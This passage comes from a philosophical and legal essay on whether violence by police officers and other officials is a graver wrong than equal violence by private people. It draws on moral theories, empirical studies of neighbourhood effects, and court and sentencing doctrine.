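The account fits many encounters with the police. Suppose an officer stops a driver on an empty road and starts to hit her. If she fights back, he may shoot her or charge her with assault. Many American states forbid using force to resist even an unlawful arrest, though the law generally allows self-defense against excessive force. She has to decide within seconds whether she is facing only an unlawful arrest or excessive force. If she complains later, the officer's colleagues may investigate, and he will have written the incident report.

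American figures suggest that her prospects are poor. Butler reports that prosecutors charged 47 officers over unlawful shootings between 2005 and 2014, and that 11 of them were convicted. There are about 1,000 fatal police shootings a year, so convictions are rare, though many of the shootings are presumably lawful and the figures don't show how often a guilty officer escapes conviction. Butler sees a categorical moral difference between crimes that the state punishes harshly and violence that it authorizes and commits with impunity.

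Victims can also sue, but American courts often grant officers qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to the law professor Nadia Banteka, in *Policing as Injustice*, courts commonly refuse to examine a new kind of misconduct unless an earlier ruling has declared that precise behaviour unconstitutional. They can dismiss the case without deciding whether the officer's conduct was constitutional, so the next victim of the same conduct has no ruling to rely on either. Banteka thinks courts that do this treat preventable violence as mere misfortune.

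But these victims are helpless because their attackers have impunity, and private attackers can have that too. Butler notes that for a period in American history, the authorities largely failed to prosecute crimes against Black people. A Black family attacked by a white mob at that time had nobody to turn to, even if nobody in the mob held office. An officer in a town with honest prosecutors and a good complaints system has much less power over his victim than the mob had.

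Pettit's account is also awkward to use for measuring how wrong an assault is, because domination exists before anybody gets hurt. If two officers have the same unchecked power and only one is violent, both dominate the residents to the same extent. Much of the blame for that domination belongs to the legislators and judges who left the power unchecked.

A republican could answer that the violent officer exploits the residents' helplessness and the other officer does not. This seems right, since a nurse who hits a bedridden patient does something worse than a person who hits a healthy adult, even if the injuries are the same. If so, domination can make an official assault a graver wrong to the victim herself, which the appeal to the citizens' name could not show. How much graver depends on how helpless she was. The same reasoning applies to the nurse, so it gives no extra weight to public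 office as such.

### A public judgment that the victim counts for less

The philosopher Jean Hampton held that a wrong is more than a harm. A wrongdoer treats the victim as if she were worth less than she is, and the act conveys this to her and to others. Hampton, following Kant, thought that the act denies the victim's worth but cannot lower it, and she saw punishment as a way to reaffirm that worth.

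This applies to strangers as much as to officers, since a stranger who breaks someone's arm out of temper also treats her as if she hardly mattered. To explain why the officer's act is worse, one has to add that his contempt carries an authority that the stranger's lacks. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes give this some support in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), arguing that what a state does can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses. In their view, what an act expresses depends on the meaning that people in that society could recognize if someone pointed it out, and not only on what officials privately had in mind or how people react. A town council that opens separate swimming pools for Black and white residents expresses contempt for the Black residents even if the pools are equally good and the councillors mean well.

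The political theorist Katherine Eddy (2006), in *On Revaluing the Currency of Human Rights*, tries to isolate what the state's involvement adds to a wrong. She imagines two women who are afraid to speak. The Mafia has threatened one with serious repercussions if she criticizes its activities, and the state has threatened the other with the same repercussions. Both lose the same freedom for the same reason, but Eddy thinks only the state threatens its victim's human dignity, which she defines as a person's reasonable sense of her own worth as a human being. A neighbour who steals a car disrespects its owner but doesn't usually make her doubt that worth.

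Eddy explains the difference by the outward presumption that what a state does is legitimate. The state teaches the woman it silences that she must keep quiet and that it is right for her to do so. But legitimacy alone doesn't explain the difference. Eddy compares the silenced woman with a member of the George W. Bush Fan Club who keeps criticizing Bush at its dinners. The board threatens to expel the member, perhaps quite reasonably. She can criticize him elsewhere, and she has no claim to belong to a fan club simply as a human being. A citizen can't easily leave her state, and it owes her equal concern whatever her opinions are.

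Eddy admits that some readers will not share her intuition about the Mafia. She also rejects the claim that only states can threaten human dignity, because rape and torture threaten it whoever commits them. This suggests that the state's involvement may add proportionately more to lesser harms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the public insult always adds 5 units of gravity. If a stranger's slap has a gravity of 5, an officer's has a gravity of 10, so w is 2. If a stranger's act of torture has a gravity of 500, an officer's has a gravity of 505, so w is barely above 1. An expressive theorist could reply that a graver injury conveys a worse insult, so the addition grows with the harm. Without some such argument, we have no reason to expect the same multiplier for slaps and torture.

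The legal theorist Matthew Adler, in an article published alongside Anderson and Pildes's, denied that the meaning of an act has any basic moral importance. Applied to the swimming pools, his view would be that the council acts wrongly because it stigmatizes people, excludes them unfairly or acts from prejudice, and that the policy's meaning is not a further wrong. A defender of the expressive view can reply that the exclusion would be less unfair without that meaning, since people don't mind separate changing rooms for children. But then the meaning helps explain why the exclusion is unfair, and is not a separate wrong to add to the total.

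An officer who loses his temper may also be expressing only his own judgment. If the city arrests him that evening and the mayor apologizes, the city's official position is that the passer-by matters a good deal. The public insult comes mostly from how the authorities respond. Eddy takes from Pogge the example of a man whom private people attack because of his ethnicity or religion, while the state ignores the violence and so treats him as not worth protecting. He may have suffered a worse public insult than the victim of an officer whom the courts promptly punished.

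Secret violence raises a further difficulty. In the earlier case of an officer in plain clothes, nobody ever learns that the attacker was an officer, so nobody receives a message from the state. Anderson and Pildes could say that his act still has the meaning people would recognize if they knew the facts. Someone who finds this reply strained will conclude that the insult matters only because of what people come to believe, and so has no intrinsic weight.

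### Turning politics against people

Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. In *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban argues that "humanity" here refers to our nature as political animals, and that all of humankind has an interest in repressing such crimes.

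Luban starts from the claim that human beings have to live together. *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* argues that they can't do this without artificial political organization, which always poses some threat to their well-being and, in extreme cases, to their survival. Crimes against humanity are the worst of these threats, and Luban calls them "politics gone cancerous". Because people can't give up politics, everyone lives with this danger.

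Richard Vernon, a political theorist, independently reached a similar view. Both hold that attacks on groups are especially serious when they are a matter of policy, because the state then perverts politics by using its power to attack the people it ought to protect. This resembles Gardner's idea that a violent officer does the opposite of his duty, but here political organization as a whole goes wrong. A government that plans a massacre can use the census to find its victims, the railways to move them and the police to hold them. People built those institutions to make life safer. It seems plausible that such a massacre is worse, in one way, than an equally deadly attack by a private cult.

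The theory does not fit the officer in the original pair well, because he lost his temper and was not carrying out a policy. A massacre perverts politics because institutions work together to attack people. They didn't in the officer's case, so his assault is not a smaller version of the same wrong. The theory applies better to the police station where officers routinely beat suspects and their superiors approve, though even that falls far short of the crimes that Luban and Vernon have in mind.

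Humankind's shared interest in repressing these crimes is also a better argument about who may punish them than about how grave each wrong is. It helps to explain why a court in one country might try an official from another. A person killed by a genocidal militia may not have suffered a greater wrong than a person killed by a racist neighbour. If state crimes are worse because states are so dangerous and hard to escape, the extra weight comes from the danger. Blunt finds no consensus on what makes crimes against humanity especially repugnant and uses the legal definition as a placeholder.

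### The five cases

The accounts differ on the five cases. The table shows whether each account gives a reason to think that the attacker's public role, real or apparent, adds something bad beyond the broken arm.

| Case | In the citizens' name | Domination | Public judgment | Perverted politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on leave | No | Only if his colleagues would shield him | No | No |
| Impostor in uniform | No | Briefly | Only until the victim learns the truth | No |
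| Private prison guard | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the authorities tolerate it | Only if abuse is policy |
| Gang that governs | Doubtful | Yes | Only if residents see its rule as legitimate | Only if it attacks residents as policy |
| Lawful but unjust order | Yes | Yes, unless the minority had a fair share in making the law | Yes | If it is part of a wider attack on the minority |

The mere fact that the man in the parking quarrel is a police officer makes no difference on any of the accounts. That changes if he shows his badge, or if the other driver recognizes him and is afraid to call the police, because he is then using his position even though he is on leave.

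During the attack, the impostor's victim is in much the same position as a real officer's victim. She gets out of the car because she thinks she has to, and she may not dare to fight back. Afterwards she can go to the police, who have every reason to catch a man who impersonates them. Anyone who thinks the two attacks are equally bad must be responding to what the victim believes. Thinking the real officer's attack is worse, even before she looks for help, requires a reason that depends on real authority. One such reason is that a real officer acts in the citizens' name, whereas the impostor no more acts for them than a forger acts for the person whose signature he copies. But this difference does not show that the victim herself suffers a graver wrong.

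The prison guard works for a private company, but this makes little difference, because a court sent the prisoner to the prison and the state pays the company to keep him there. Unlike a shopper dealing with a shopping centre's private guard, the prisoner can't leave, and he depends on the guards for food, medicine and permission to see a doctor about his arm. A government that gave extra weight only to violence by its own employees would leave out this prisoner for no good reason.

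Pogge thinks official wrongs can also be committed outside government. Alì quotes him as saying that the leaders of a guerrilla movement or a large corporation can probably violate human rights too, so the leaders of a gang that runs a district might also be able to. Even if they can, they don't necessarily act in the residents' name. Steinhoff describes a local strongwoman called Angela, who collects taxes and provides protection, schools and health services in a lawless area. She puts anyone who refuses to pay in her private jail. She spends part of the money on a hundred minions, who help her push a rock onto a boarding house full of poor people. Steinhoff regards Angela and the minions as guilty of murder or manslaughter and the taxpayers as guilty of nothing, even though they foresaw that she would use some of the money this way.

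The shopkeeper in the gang's district is probably more helpless than someone attacked by an officer in a town with working courts. If only helplessness mattered, the enforcer's assault would be worse. People who still think the officer's assault is worse have to appeal to something the gang lacks, and the most promising candidate is Eddy's presumption of legitimacy. But that presumption is a matter of degree. Residents may see some legitimacy in a gang that has run the schools and settled disputes for twenty years, and may no longer see it in a police force they have feared for just as long.

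The officer who carries the woman out of the park uses his authority exactly as the statute tells him to, so he does not misuse it in any legal sense. He may also be less to blame than an officer who attacks someone out of temper, because he believes he is doing his job. Yet the accounts based on acting in the citizens' name and on public judgment apply more strongly to him. The legislature passed the law openly, voters could press for its repeal, and nobody can dismiss the woman's injury as the act of one bad officer. If she goes to court, the judge will tell her that the officer was right. Pettit would also ask whether the minority had a fair share of control over the legislature. If it did, the woman might have been outvoted without being dominated, though it is hard to imagine a group with a fair share of power agreeing to such a law.

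The officer in the original pair is at the other extreme. No statute told him to break the passer-by's arm, and the city can disown what he did. What his authority adds to the wrong depends largely on whether he used it to make her submit and whether anyone will help her afterwards. If he grabbed her without giving an order, and his colleagues arrested him within minutes, these four accounts give little reason to think that she suffered a graver wrong than the stranger's victim. Almost the only reason left to think so would be the officer's duty to protect her.

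## Does official violence do more harm to people other than the victim?

A welfarist can answer the arguments about duties and public authority by saying that official violence seems worse because it does more harm. After an officer breaks a passer-by's arm, the victim's neighbours may become afraid of the police they would once have called for help, and their children may sleep badly. The welfarist concludes that, with these losses included, the officer's assault does more harm than a stranger's, so we don't need a special duty to explain why people judge them differently.

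Researchers can partly test whether official violence does more harm to people other than the victim by comparing it with private violence that injured the victim equally. Few have made this comparison. Showing that police violence hurts bystanders isn't enough, because other violence hurts them too.

### Killings near students' homes

The economist Desmond Ang comes closest to answering this question. In *The Effects of Police Violence on Inner-City Students* (2021), Ang combined the records of more than 700,000 public high school students in Los Angeles between 2002 and 2016, including their home addresses, with the exact place and date of more than 600 killings by police officers.

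Police kill people more often in poor neighbourhoods, where students tend to have lower grades anyway, so comparing one neighbourhood with another would mislead. Ang instead compared how results changed after a killing for students who lived within half a mile of it and students from the same area who lived slightly further away (up to three miles, according to a Fordham Institute summary). Within an area of about a square mile, the exact time and place of these killings seem close to random, so the killing probably caused any sudden gap between the groups.

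Students who lived near a killing missed more school in the following week. Their grade point average fell by about 0.08 on a 4-point scale and took several semesters to recover. They were about 15 per cent more likely to be diagnosed with emotional disturbance, a special education category associated with trauma, and about 3 per cent less likely to finish high school. Ang estimates that each killing led three students of colour, on average, to drop out.

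Ang then did a similar analysis of criminal homicides. A criminal shooting, like most police killings, involves gunfire and a death near students' homes, but it doesn't involve an officer's use of force. If students react more strongly to police killings, the death alone can't explain the difference.

They did react more strongly, though Ang has given two figures for the difference. In EconoFact's *Wider Effects of Police Killings in Minority Neighborhoods* (2020), which summarizes the working paper, Ang wrote that police killings affected grades twice as much as criminal homicides did. In *Episode 50* (2021) of the podcast Probable Causation, Ang said that the effect of a police killing was about 50 per cent larger than that of a criminal homicide.

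Many of the police killings were presumably lawful, so they don't count as official violence. About half the people killed had a gun. Killings of unarmed people reduced grades about twice as much as killings of people with guns, so the gap between wrongful police killings and criminal homicides may be wider than it is in the overall figures.

The killings being compared differ in more than whether a police officer was responsible. Criminal homicides are much more common than police killings in Los Angeles, so students may have grown used to them. The people killed may also differ in age or in how well the neighbours knew them. Grades are also only a rough measure of how well a student's life is going.

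Police killings of Black and Hispanic people affected Black and Hispanic students, but Ang found no significant effect on white or Asian students, or from police killings of white or Asian people. The effects of criminal homicides differed little by the victim's race. Ang suggests that students were responding to perceived injustice and discrimination as well as to violence. If this is right, and official violence gets extra weight only from its side effects, that weight will vary with who lives nearby. An unjustified police killing that had little effect on the neighbours would get little or no extra weight.

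A ratio of 1.5 or 2 in the effect on grades is also not a value for w, because the death itself is a large part of the harm in both cases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the victim of a killing loses 1,000 units of welfare, and that the neighbours lose 50 in total after a criminal homicide and 100 after a police killing. The total losses are 1,050 and 1,100, so w is only about 1.05. Side effects matter far more when the injury is small and the audience is large. If a person whose arm is broken by an officer loses 10 units and a whole city loses 1,000 from seeing the video, almost all the harm is to other people.

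Economists have found a similar contrast in Chile. In August 2011, during a wave of student protests, a policeman in Santiago fired a submachine gun to disperse protesters, and a stray bullet killed a sixteen-year-old, Manuel Gutiérrez. *Police Violence, Student Protests, and Educational Performance* (González and Prem, 2022) compares 739 of his schoolmates with 21,810 similar students at other schools. The schoolmates became 7 percentage points less likely to skip school on days of street protests, when the comparison group's rate was 33 per cent. They also became 29 points less likely to take the university entrance exam, which 86 per cent of the comparison group took. Their grades fell and more of them dropped out, but these changes could be due to chance.

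González and Prem did not find the same change in protest behaviour after killings of teenagers by people other than the police. This supports the welfarist less than it seems to, because a police killing makes protesting seem dangerous in a way that a gang killing doesn't. The study also covers only one police killing and one school. Students who only lived near the shooting kept protesting as before, which suggests that knowing the victim mattered more in this case than living nearby.

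### Whether people stop calling the police

The welfarist also expects official violence to make people less willing to ask for help. In October 2004, off-duty police officers at a party in Milwaukee accused a Black man named Frank Jude of stealing a police badge and beat him. An on-duty officer who came to the scene stamped on Jude's face until he heard bones break. A local newspaper reported the beating in February 2005.

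Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, counted the weekly emergency calls reporting crime from each of the city's 596 census block groups, before and after the article. They used the earlier trend to estimate how many calls residents would otherwise have made, adjusting for recorded crime and the time of year. Residents made about 110,000 calls over the following year, which the study estimated was about 22,200 fewer than expected. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56 per cent of the shortfall. Calls about car accidents didn't fall, so the cause was probably not a general problem with the emergency line.

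In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), the political scientist Michael Zoorob found that this result depended on the final week of data, 47 weeks after the article, when the number of calls was very unusual. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant fall. Zoorob also found no fall using methods that rely less on weeks far from the article.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, replied with new estimates that excluded the unusual week but adjusted for temperature. The article had appeared in February, when crime and calls are both lowest, and calls then rose more slowly than crime as the weather warmed. In these estimates, calls fell below the expected level and recovered within a few months.

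Desmond and colleagues regard this as highly consistent with their original findings. But they originally found an effect that lasted more than a year, and the figure of 22,200 lost calls depends on that. The temperature adjustment is sensible, though it's a little worrying that they added it only after the criticism. The Milwaukee data probably support little more than a short fall in calls.

Desmond and colleagues had also pointed to 87 homicides in the six months from March 2005, 32 per cent more than in the same months of other years. If people died because residents had stopped reporting crime, the beating would have done enormous harm to people other than the victim. But homicides can rise over one spring and summer for many reasons. In other cases, calls in Milwaukee fell after news of another local beating and of a police killing in New York, but rose after a police killing in California.

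A count of emergency calls also mixes up how much crime there is with how willing people are to report it. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, tried to separate the two with microphones that detect gunfire. They studied 13 American cities in 2020, before and after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Calls per detected gunshot fell by more than half after the murder and stayed low for the rest of the year.

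Part of that fall comes from the rise in gunfire, not from a loss of trust. The main measure is the ratio of calls about every kind of crime to detected gunshots. Because gunshots more than doubled, the ratio would have fallen sharply even if other crime had stayed the same and people had kept reporting everything as before. But total calls also fell by nearly a quarter in the weeks after the murder. In a national survey, people who were victims of crime after the murder were more likely to say they hadn't called the police because they mistrusted them or feared harassment.

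The evidence that trust fell after Floyd's murder is therefore fairly good, though the pandemic and the protests make it hard to estimate by how much. None of these studies of emergency calls compares police violence with a similar assault by a private person. That comparison is less necessary here than it is for grades, because news of a violent stranger gives people no obvious reason to stop calling the police. A bigger problem is that the studies cover famous cases, from which we can learn little about an assault that only one street hears about. Roughly 80 per cent of the police killings in Ang's study of students were not mentioned in any of six local newspapers.

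### Mental health and betrayal

Jacob Bor and colleagues looked for effects across whole states in *Police killings and their spillover effects on the mental health of black Americans* (2018). They used a national survey that included about 100,000 Black adults, in which respondents reported how many of the previous 30 days their mental health had not been good. Black respondents reported about 0.14 more of these days for each police killing of an unarmed Black person in their state over the previous three months. White respondents showed no such effect, and neither group seemed to react to killings of armed Black people.

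The criminologists Justin Nix and M. James Lozada rechecked the list of killings and concluded that 91 cases were wrongly on it, because the person was armed or because no officer had killed him in the line of duty. When they recoded those cases, the estimates shrank and the main effect was no longer statistically significant. Some of this dispute is about which killings should count. An off-duty officer who kills someone in a private quarrel may not be using his office, but neighbours who hear only that an officer killed a man could be just as frightened. Still, a result that loses significance after such a correction is weak evidence. Bor and colleagues also did not compare police killings with criminal homicides, so even their original estimate does not show that killings by the police do more harm.

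Some of the additional harm may fall on the victim. The psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the term "institutional betrayal" for cases in which an institution that people depend on fails to prevent a wrong or responds badly to it. In *Dangerous Safe Havens* (2013), they surveyed 345 female college students, of whom 233 reported an unwanted sexual experience. Nearly half of those 233 also reported institutional betrayal, and these women had more anxiety and dissociation than those who reported an unwanted sexual experience without it.

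This fits Mill's remark about being failed by something one relied on, but it is a correlation from a single survey. Women who were already more distressed may have judged their institutions more harshly, or may have needed more help and so been refused more often. The institutions had also usually failed to help, rather than carried out the assault themselves. If betrayal does deepen the injury, someone whose arm was broken by an officer may be worse off than someone with the same fracture caused by a stranger, and a welfarist will count that extra harm.

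### Violence that nobody hears about

Most of these effects depend on people finding out about the violence. More than three months passed between Jude's beating and the newspaper article, and Desmond and colleagues found that calls from Black neighbourhoods did not change in the weeks right after the beating. The article made the consequences of the beating worse, but it would be odd to say that it made what the officers had done in October more seriously wrong.

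Jude knew that police officers had attacked him, so his case still involves some side effects. The case of the plain-clothes officer whom nobody ever identifies comes closer to having none. Suppose he breaks a woman's arm from behind in a dark alley and dies of a heart attack that night, so he can't do it again or set an example to his colleagues. In another city, a private citizen does the same thing to another woman and also dies that night. Anyone who still thinks the officer did something worse must have a reason besides side effects.

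Many people would probably still think the officer's attack was worse, though perhaps with less conviction. The welfarist can answer that we shouldn't trust this reaction. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that we acquire our moral intuitions for the situations we are likely to meet, and that they are a poor guide to bizarre ones. In real life, colleagues usually notice when an officer is violent, and residents talk about it. People learn to condemn police violence strongly, and the habit persists even when they imagine a case in which the officer's heart attack keeps his violence secret. The officer also couldn't have known that his secret would be safe, so his attack risked causing public fear and distrust in a way that the stranger's didn't.

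The point about risk is fair, but we can change the case so that both men are certain nobody will find out. The appeal to habit is harder to assess, since it could explain away almost any intuition about an unusual case. It would be more convincing if people had similar trouble setting publicity aside elsewhere, and they don't seem to. Suppose two muggers each break someone's arm, and a newspaper puts one of the attacks on its front page and frightens thousands of readers. Hardly anyone would think that the mugger in the newspaper had wronged his victim more seriously.

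Violence within families raises a further problem for the habit explanation. A stranger who attacks children in a park will frighten a whole town, while a father who beats his son may frighten nobody outside the house. If our intuitions simply followed public fear, we would think the father's violence less serious, but most people think it more serious. The welfarist can reply that the son suffers more because he depends on his father, which is surely true of most children. But if a father attacks his grown son from behind in the dark, and the son never learns who did it, the attack still seems worse than one by a stranger, even though the son feels no betrayal.

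Ang's results also suggest that welfarists may have the explanation partly backwards. If students suffer more after a police killing because they think it unjust, their judgment that it is worse causes some of the harm. A welfarist can count that harm whether or not the judgment is correct, but the harm can't fully explain why people made the judgment.

Cover-ups are also a problem for the welfarist. If official violence is worse only because of its effects on other people, a police chief who hides a beating has made it less bad. The welfarist will reply that hidden violence tends to continue, and that exposing it can lead to reform. Ang says in Probable Causation that police killings in Los Angeles led more local residents to register and vote, and increased support for softer penalties for minor crimes. This is a good practical reason not to hide beatings. But if the officer has died and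 there is nothing left to reform, the welfarist has to welcome the concealment, which most people would see as a second wrong.

None of this proves that the intuition about the alley is correct. Koehler and Gershoff's work on airbags gives some reason to be wary of feelings about betrayal by a protector, and a person who feels no difference between the two alleys isn't obviously overlooking anything. Someone who does feel a difference may find it small. She might set w at 1.1 for the alley and at 3 for a beating that a whole city watches on the news. Most of the extra weight in the televised case would then come from fear and distrust, which a welfarist would count anyway.

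## How does the law weigh official status?

Legislators and judges have to answer these questions, because they decide what an injured person may claim and how long an attacker goes to prison. An attacker's public office can add years to his sentence or thousands of pounds to the damages, but it can also give him a defence that nobody else has.

### Extra damages

English courts normally award damages to compensate the victim, but they can add exemplary damages to punish the wrongdoer. The House of Lords restricted exemplary damages in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964). Lord Devlin kept them only for oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional acts by servants of the government, for wrongdoers who expect to profit even after paying compensation, and for cases where a statute expressly allows them.

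Devlin decided that powerful private people and companies did not belong on the list. If a rich company breaks the law to crush a small rival, it must pay for the damage, but a court should not punish it simply for being stronger. He wrote that government is different because "the servants of the government are also the servants of the people", a passage repeated in the House of Lords' *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary*. His reason is therefore a duty of service, not unequal power. That duty covers tax inspectors and council librarians as well as the police, so it is wider than Gardner's duty to protect.

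*Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* involved forgery rather than violence. According to i-law's summary of the case, Kuddus had complained to the police about the theft of some £6,000 worth of goods from his home, and a constable forged his signature on a statement withdrawing the complaint. The House of Lords allowed his claim for exemplary damages to go ahead. It held that such awards depend on how the official behaved, not on which legal wrong he committed, according to the Law Gazette.

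In 1997 the Court of Appeal gave juries guidelines for exemplary damages in claims against the Metropolitan Police. Awards would rarely be less than £5,000, only especially bad conduct could justify £25,000, and the maximum was £50,000, for cases directly involving officers of at least superintendent rank. If a jury adds £5,000 to £1,000 in compensation for a minor assault, the police pay six times what a private person would owe. If the compensation is £100,000, the same £5,000 adds only 5 per cent. The money usually comes from police funds, so the punishment falls on the public unless the force responds by controlling its officers better.

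### Monroe and Bivens

According to James Monroe's family, thirteen Chicago police officers broke into their home without a warrant early one morning in 1958, made Monroe and his wife stand naked in the living room and ransacked every room. Illinois law already allowed the family to sue for trespass. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), the Supreme Court decided that they could also sue under a federal statute of 1871, now known as section 1983, which covers people who violate constitutional rights while using state authority.

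Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed in a separate opinion. He thought the statute made most sense if Congress had regarded violating a constitutional right as "significantly different from and more serious than a violation of a state right", even when a single act violated both. This is probably the clearest statement by an American judge that official status can aggravate a wrong, but Harlan was interpreting what legislators had believed, not defending a moral theory. He also argued that a trespass claim over a search like Monroe's might bring only a nominal sum for damage to property, and that some constitutional injuries might bring nothing, so part of the difference was harm that ordinary claims did not cover.

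In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), federal narcotics agents had allegedly handcuffed a man in front of his wife and children and threatened to arrest the whole family. The government argued that he could sue the agents for trespass in state court, as he could sue a private trespasser. Justice William Brennan replied for the majority that a federal agent "possesses a far greater capacity for harm than an individual trespasser". A householder can bar the door against a private intruder or call the police. If the intruder claims federal authority, the householder will probably open the door, and the local police are unlikely to help.

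Brennan's reason resembles the argument from domination. It also applies to the impostor in a police uniform until the police arrive, because people will open their doors to him too when he claims authority.

The Supreme Court allowed two more kinds of claim on the model of *Bivens*, in 1979 and 1980, and then repeatedly refused to extend it further. In 2020 it rejected a claim by the parents of a fifteen-year-old Mexican boy whom a border agent had shot from the American side. In 2022 it rejected one by an innkeeper who said that a border agent had thrown him to the ground outside his inn, and in 2025 one by a federal prisoner who said that guards had beaten him. Most federal officers now face little risk of such a lawsuit. The justices in the majority held that Congress should almost always be the one to create a right to sue, so these refusals are little evidence of how grave they thought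 the wrongs were. They did not deny Brennan's claim about capacity for harm.

### A slap and a definition of torture

The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, but only treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity counts. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), two brothers, one of them seventeen at the time, said that officers at a Brussels police station had slapped them once each, on separate occasions. A first panel of the European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously that a single slap, by an officer who had lost his temper at disrespectful behaviour, was not serious enough. The court's Grand Chamber disagreed by fourteen votes to three and awarded each brother €5,000.

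The majority reasoned that any force against a person in police custody diminishes his dignity unless his own conduct has made it strictly necessary. It argued that people in custody are vulnerable, that the authorities have a duty to protect them, and that a slap humiliates them by emphasizing the officers' superiority. It did not say which of these considerations would have been enough alone. The three dissenters thought that treating an isolated slap this way trivialized the ban.

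The Convention also requires states to protect people from private violence. In 1998 the court found Britain in breach because English law had failed to protect a boy whose stepfather repeatedly beat him with a garden cane, which was far more than one slap. Comparing the two cases suggests that official status counts most when the injury is small, since a severe beating passes the threshold whoever inflicts it. We would expect this pattern if official violence involved a public insult that did not grow in proportion to the harm.

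Under the United Nations torture convention of 1984, an act is torture only if an official is involved. Article 1 requires that someone intentionally inflict severe pain or suffering for a purpose such as obtaining a confession. It also requires that a public official, or another person acting in an official capacity, inflict the pain or suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. A kidnapper who burns a victim to learn the code to a safe has not committed torture under the convention unless an official was involved in one of those ways.

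States already had laws against kidnappers and usually wanted to enforce them, but they were much less likely to prosecute their own interrogators. A treaty that obliges other countries to arrest torturers or send them for trial was therefore most useful against interrogators. Its focus on officials doesn't imply that the drafters thought the kidnapper's act less serious. International criminal law, which has a different purpose, often omits the requirement that an official be involved. In 2001, a UN tribunal decided that a person could commit torture as a war crime in the former Yugoslavia without any official taking part.

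The phrase "official capacity" can also cover people who don't work for a government. In 1999 the committee that monitors the convention considered the case of a Somali man whom Australia wanted to deport to Mogadishu, where no central government existed. It held that the armed factions there exercised powers comparable to a government's, so their members could count as acting in an official capacity. By the same reasoning, an enforcer for a gang that collects taxes and settles disputes could also count as acting in an official capacity.

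### Six levels, and what they come to in months

American federal judges consult sentencing guidelines that convert each offence into a number of levels and then into a range of months in prison. The guidelines are advisory, but a judge must calculate the range before departing from it.

Suppose a stranger breaks a hiker's arm in a national park, and the fracture needs surgery. Under the assault rules in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), aggravated assault starts at level 14 and a serious injury adds 5, for a total of 19. If the attacker was instead an on-duty park ranger convicted of wilfully violating the hiker's constitutional rights, section 2H1.1, the guideline for civil-rights offences, adds 6 levels to those 19 because he was a public official.

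A separate rule, section 3B1.3, adds 2 levels for anyone, public or private, who abuses a position of trust in a way that makes the crime significantly easier to commit or hide. The U.S. Sentencing Commission doesn't allow judges to add both increases. These are the ranges for a first offender convicted at trial:

| Attacker | Level | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 19 | 30–37 |
| Private person who abused a position of trust | 21 | 37–46 |
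| Public official | 25 | 57–71 |

Holding public office adds 27 months to the bottom of the ranger's sentencing range and 34 to the top, which makes his sentence about 1.9 times the stranger's. If judges could add both increases, he would face 70 to 87 months, at level 27. The ban on adding both seems meant to prevent counting the same abuse twice. If so, 2 of the 6 levels are for a breach of trust that a private person can also commit, and the other 4 are specific to public office. Those 4 raise the minimum from 37 months to 57.

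The ratio stays close to 1.9 for many more serious crimes, because each added level lengthens the sentence by roughly the same proportion. Adding six levels to voluntary manslaughter raises the minimum from 87 months to 168. For first-degree murder the guidelines already call for life imprisonment, so the official's extra levels make no difference. Because the ratio depends on how the table is built, it would be a stretch to treat it as the Commission's estimate of w. These figures use the November 2025 guidelines. The Commission deleted 26 rarely used adjustments effective November 2026, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026).

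The 6-level increase applies if the offender held public office at the time or acted with official authority. An off-duty officer who joins a racist attack without mentioning his job could therefore receive it if convicted of a federal civil-rights crime. Misuse of power can't easily justify the increase in his case, because he didn't use his official power.

An offense level can also rise by 6 when the official is the victim. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) reviewed the sentence of a man named Cooke, to whom the trial judge had applied this increase for an assault on law enforcement officers. The increase brought him to level 26, which, with his long criminal record, meant a range of 110 to 137 months. Without it, the range would have been 63 to 78 months. The judge ultimately sentenced him to less than 110 months. The idea that power brings heavier responsibilities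 doesn't explain the increase, because Cooke had no special duty to protect the officers. The reason may be a wish to protect people who do dangerous public work.

### Derek Chauvin's sentence

In June 2021 Judge Peter Cahill sentenced Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer who murdered George Floyd, to 270 months for second-degree murder under state law. Minnesota's guidelines set a presumptive sentence, which a judge should impose unless there is a special reason not to. For someone with no criminal record, whether a police officer or a private person, it was 150 months, within a range of 128 to 180. Cahill added 120 months, making the sentence 1.8 times as long as the presumptive one. Prosecutors had asked for 360 months, and the defence for probation.

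Cahill gave two reasons for the extra ten years. Chauvin had abused a position of trust and authority, and he had treated Floyd with particular cruelty, keeping him face down and handcuffed while Floyd begged for his life. Cahill also found that children had watched and that Chauvin had acted with other officers, but he didn't base the extra time on those findings. He rejected the prosecution's argument that Floyd was a particularly vulnerable victim.

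He didn't divide the 120 months between his two reasons, so we can't attribute the ratio of 1.8 to abuse of police authority alone. A private person who knelt on a bound man's neck for nine minutes might also get a longer sentence for cruelty. If, for illustration, each reason accounted for half the increase, abuse of authority would have added 60 months, and the ratio for that factor would be 1.4.

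### One law for everybody

The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote in 1902 that every official, from the Prime Minister to a constable or tax collector, has the same responsibility as any other citizen for acts done without legal justification. Gardner quotes this passage and defends the doctrine.

Police officers have extra permissions, such as to enter a house or detain a suspect. Under Dicey's doctrine, an officer has to plead the permission as a defence, as anybody else would. Gardner points out that private people have some special permissions too. A private bailiff may seize goods to enforce a debt, and an employee of a gas or electricity company may sometimes enter private land. When a householder sues any of them, the court asks whether the defendant had the permission, regardless of whether the employer was public or private.

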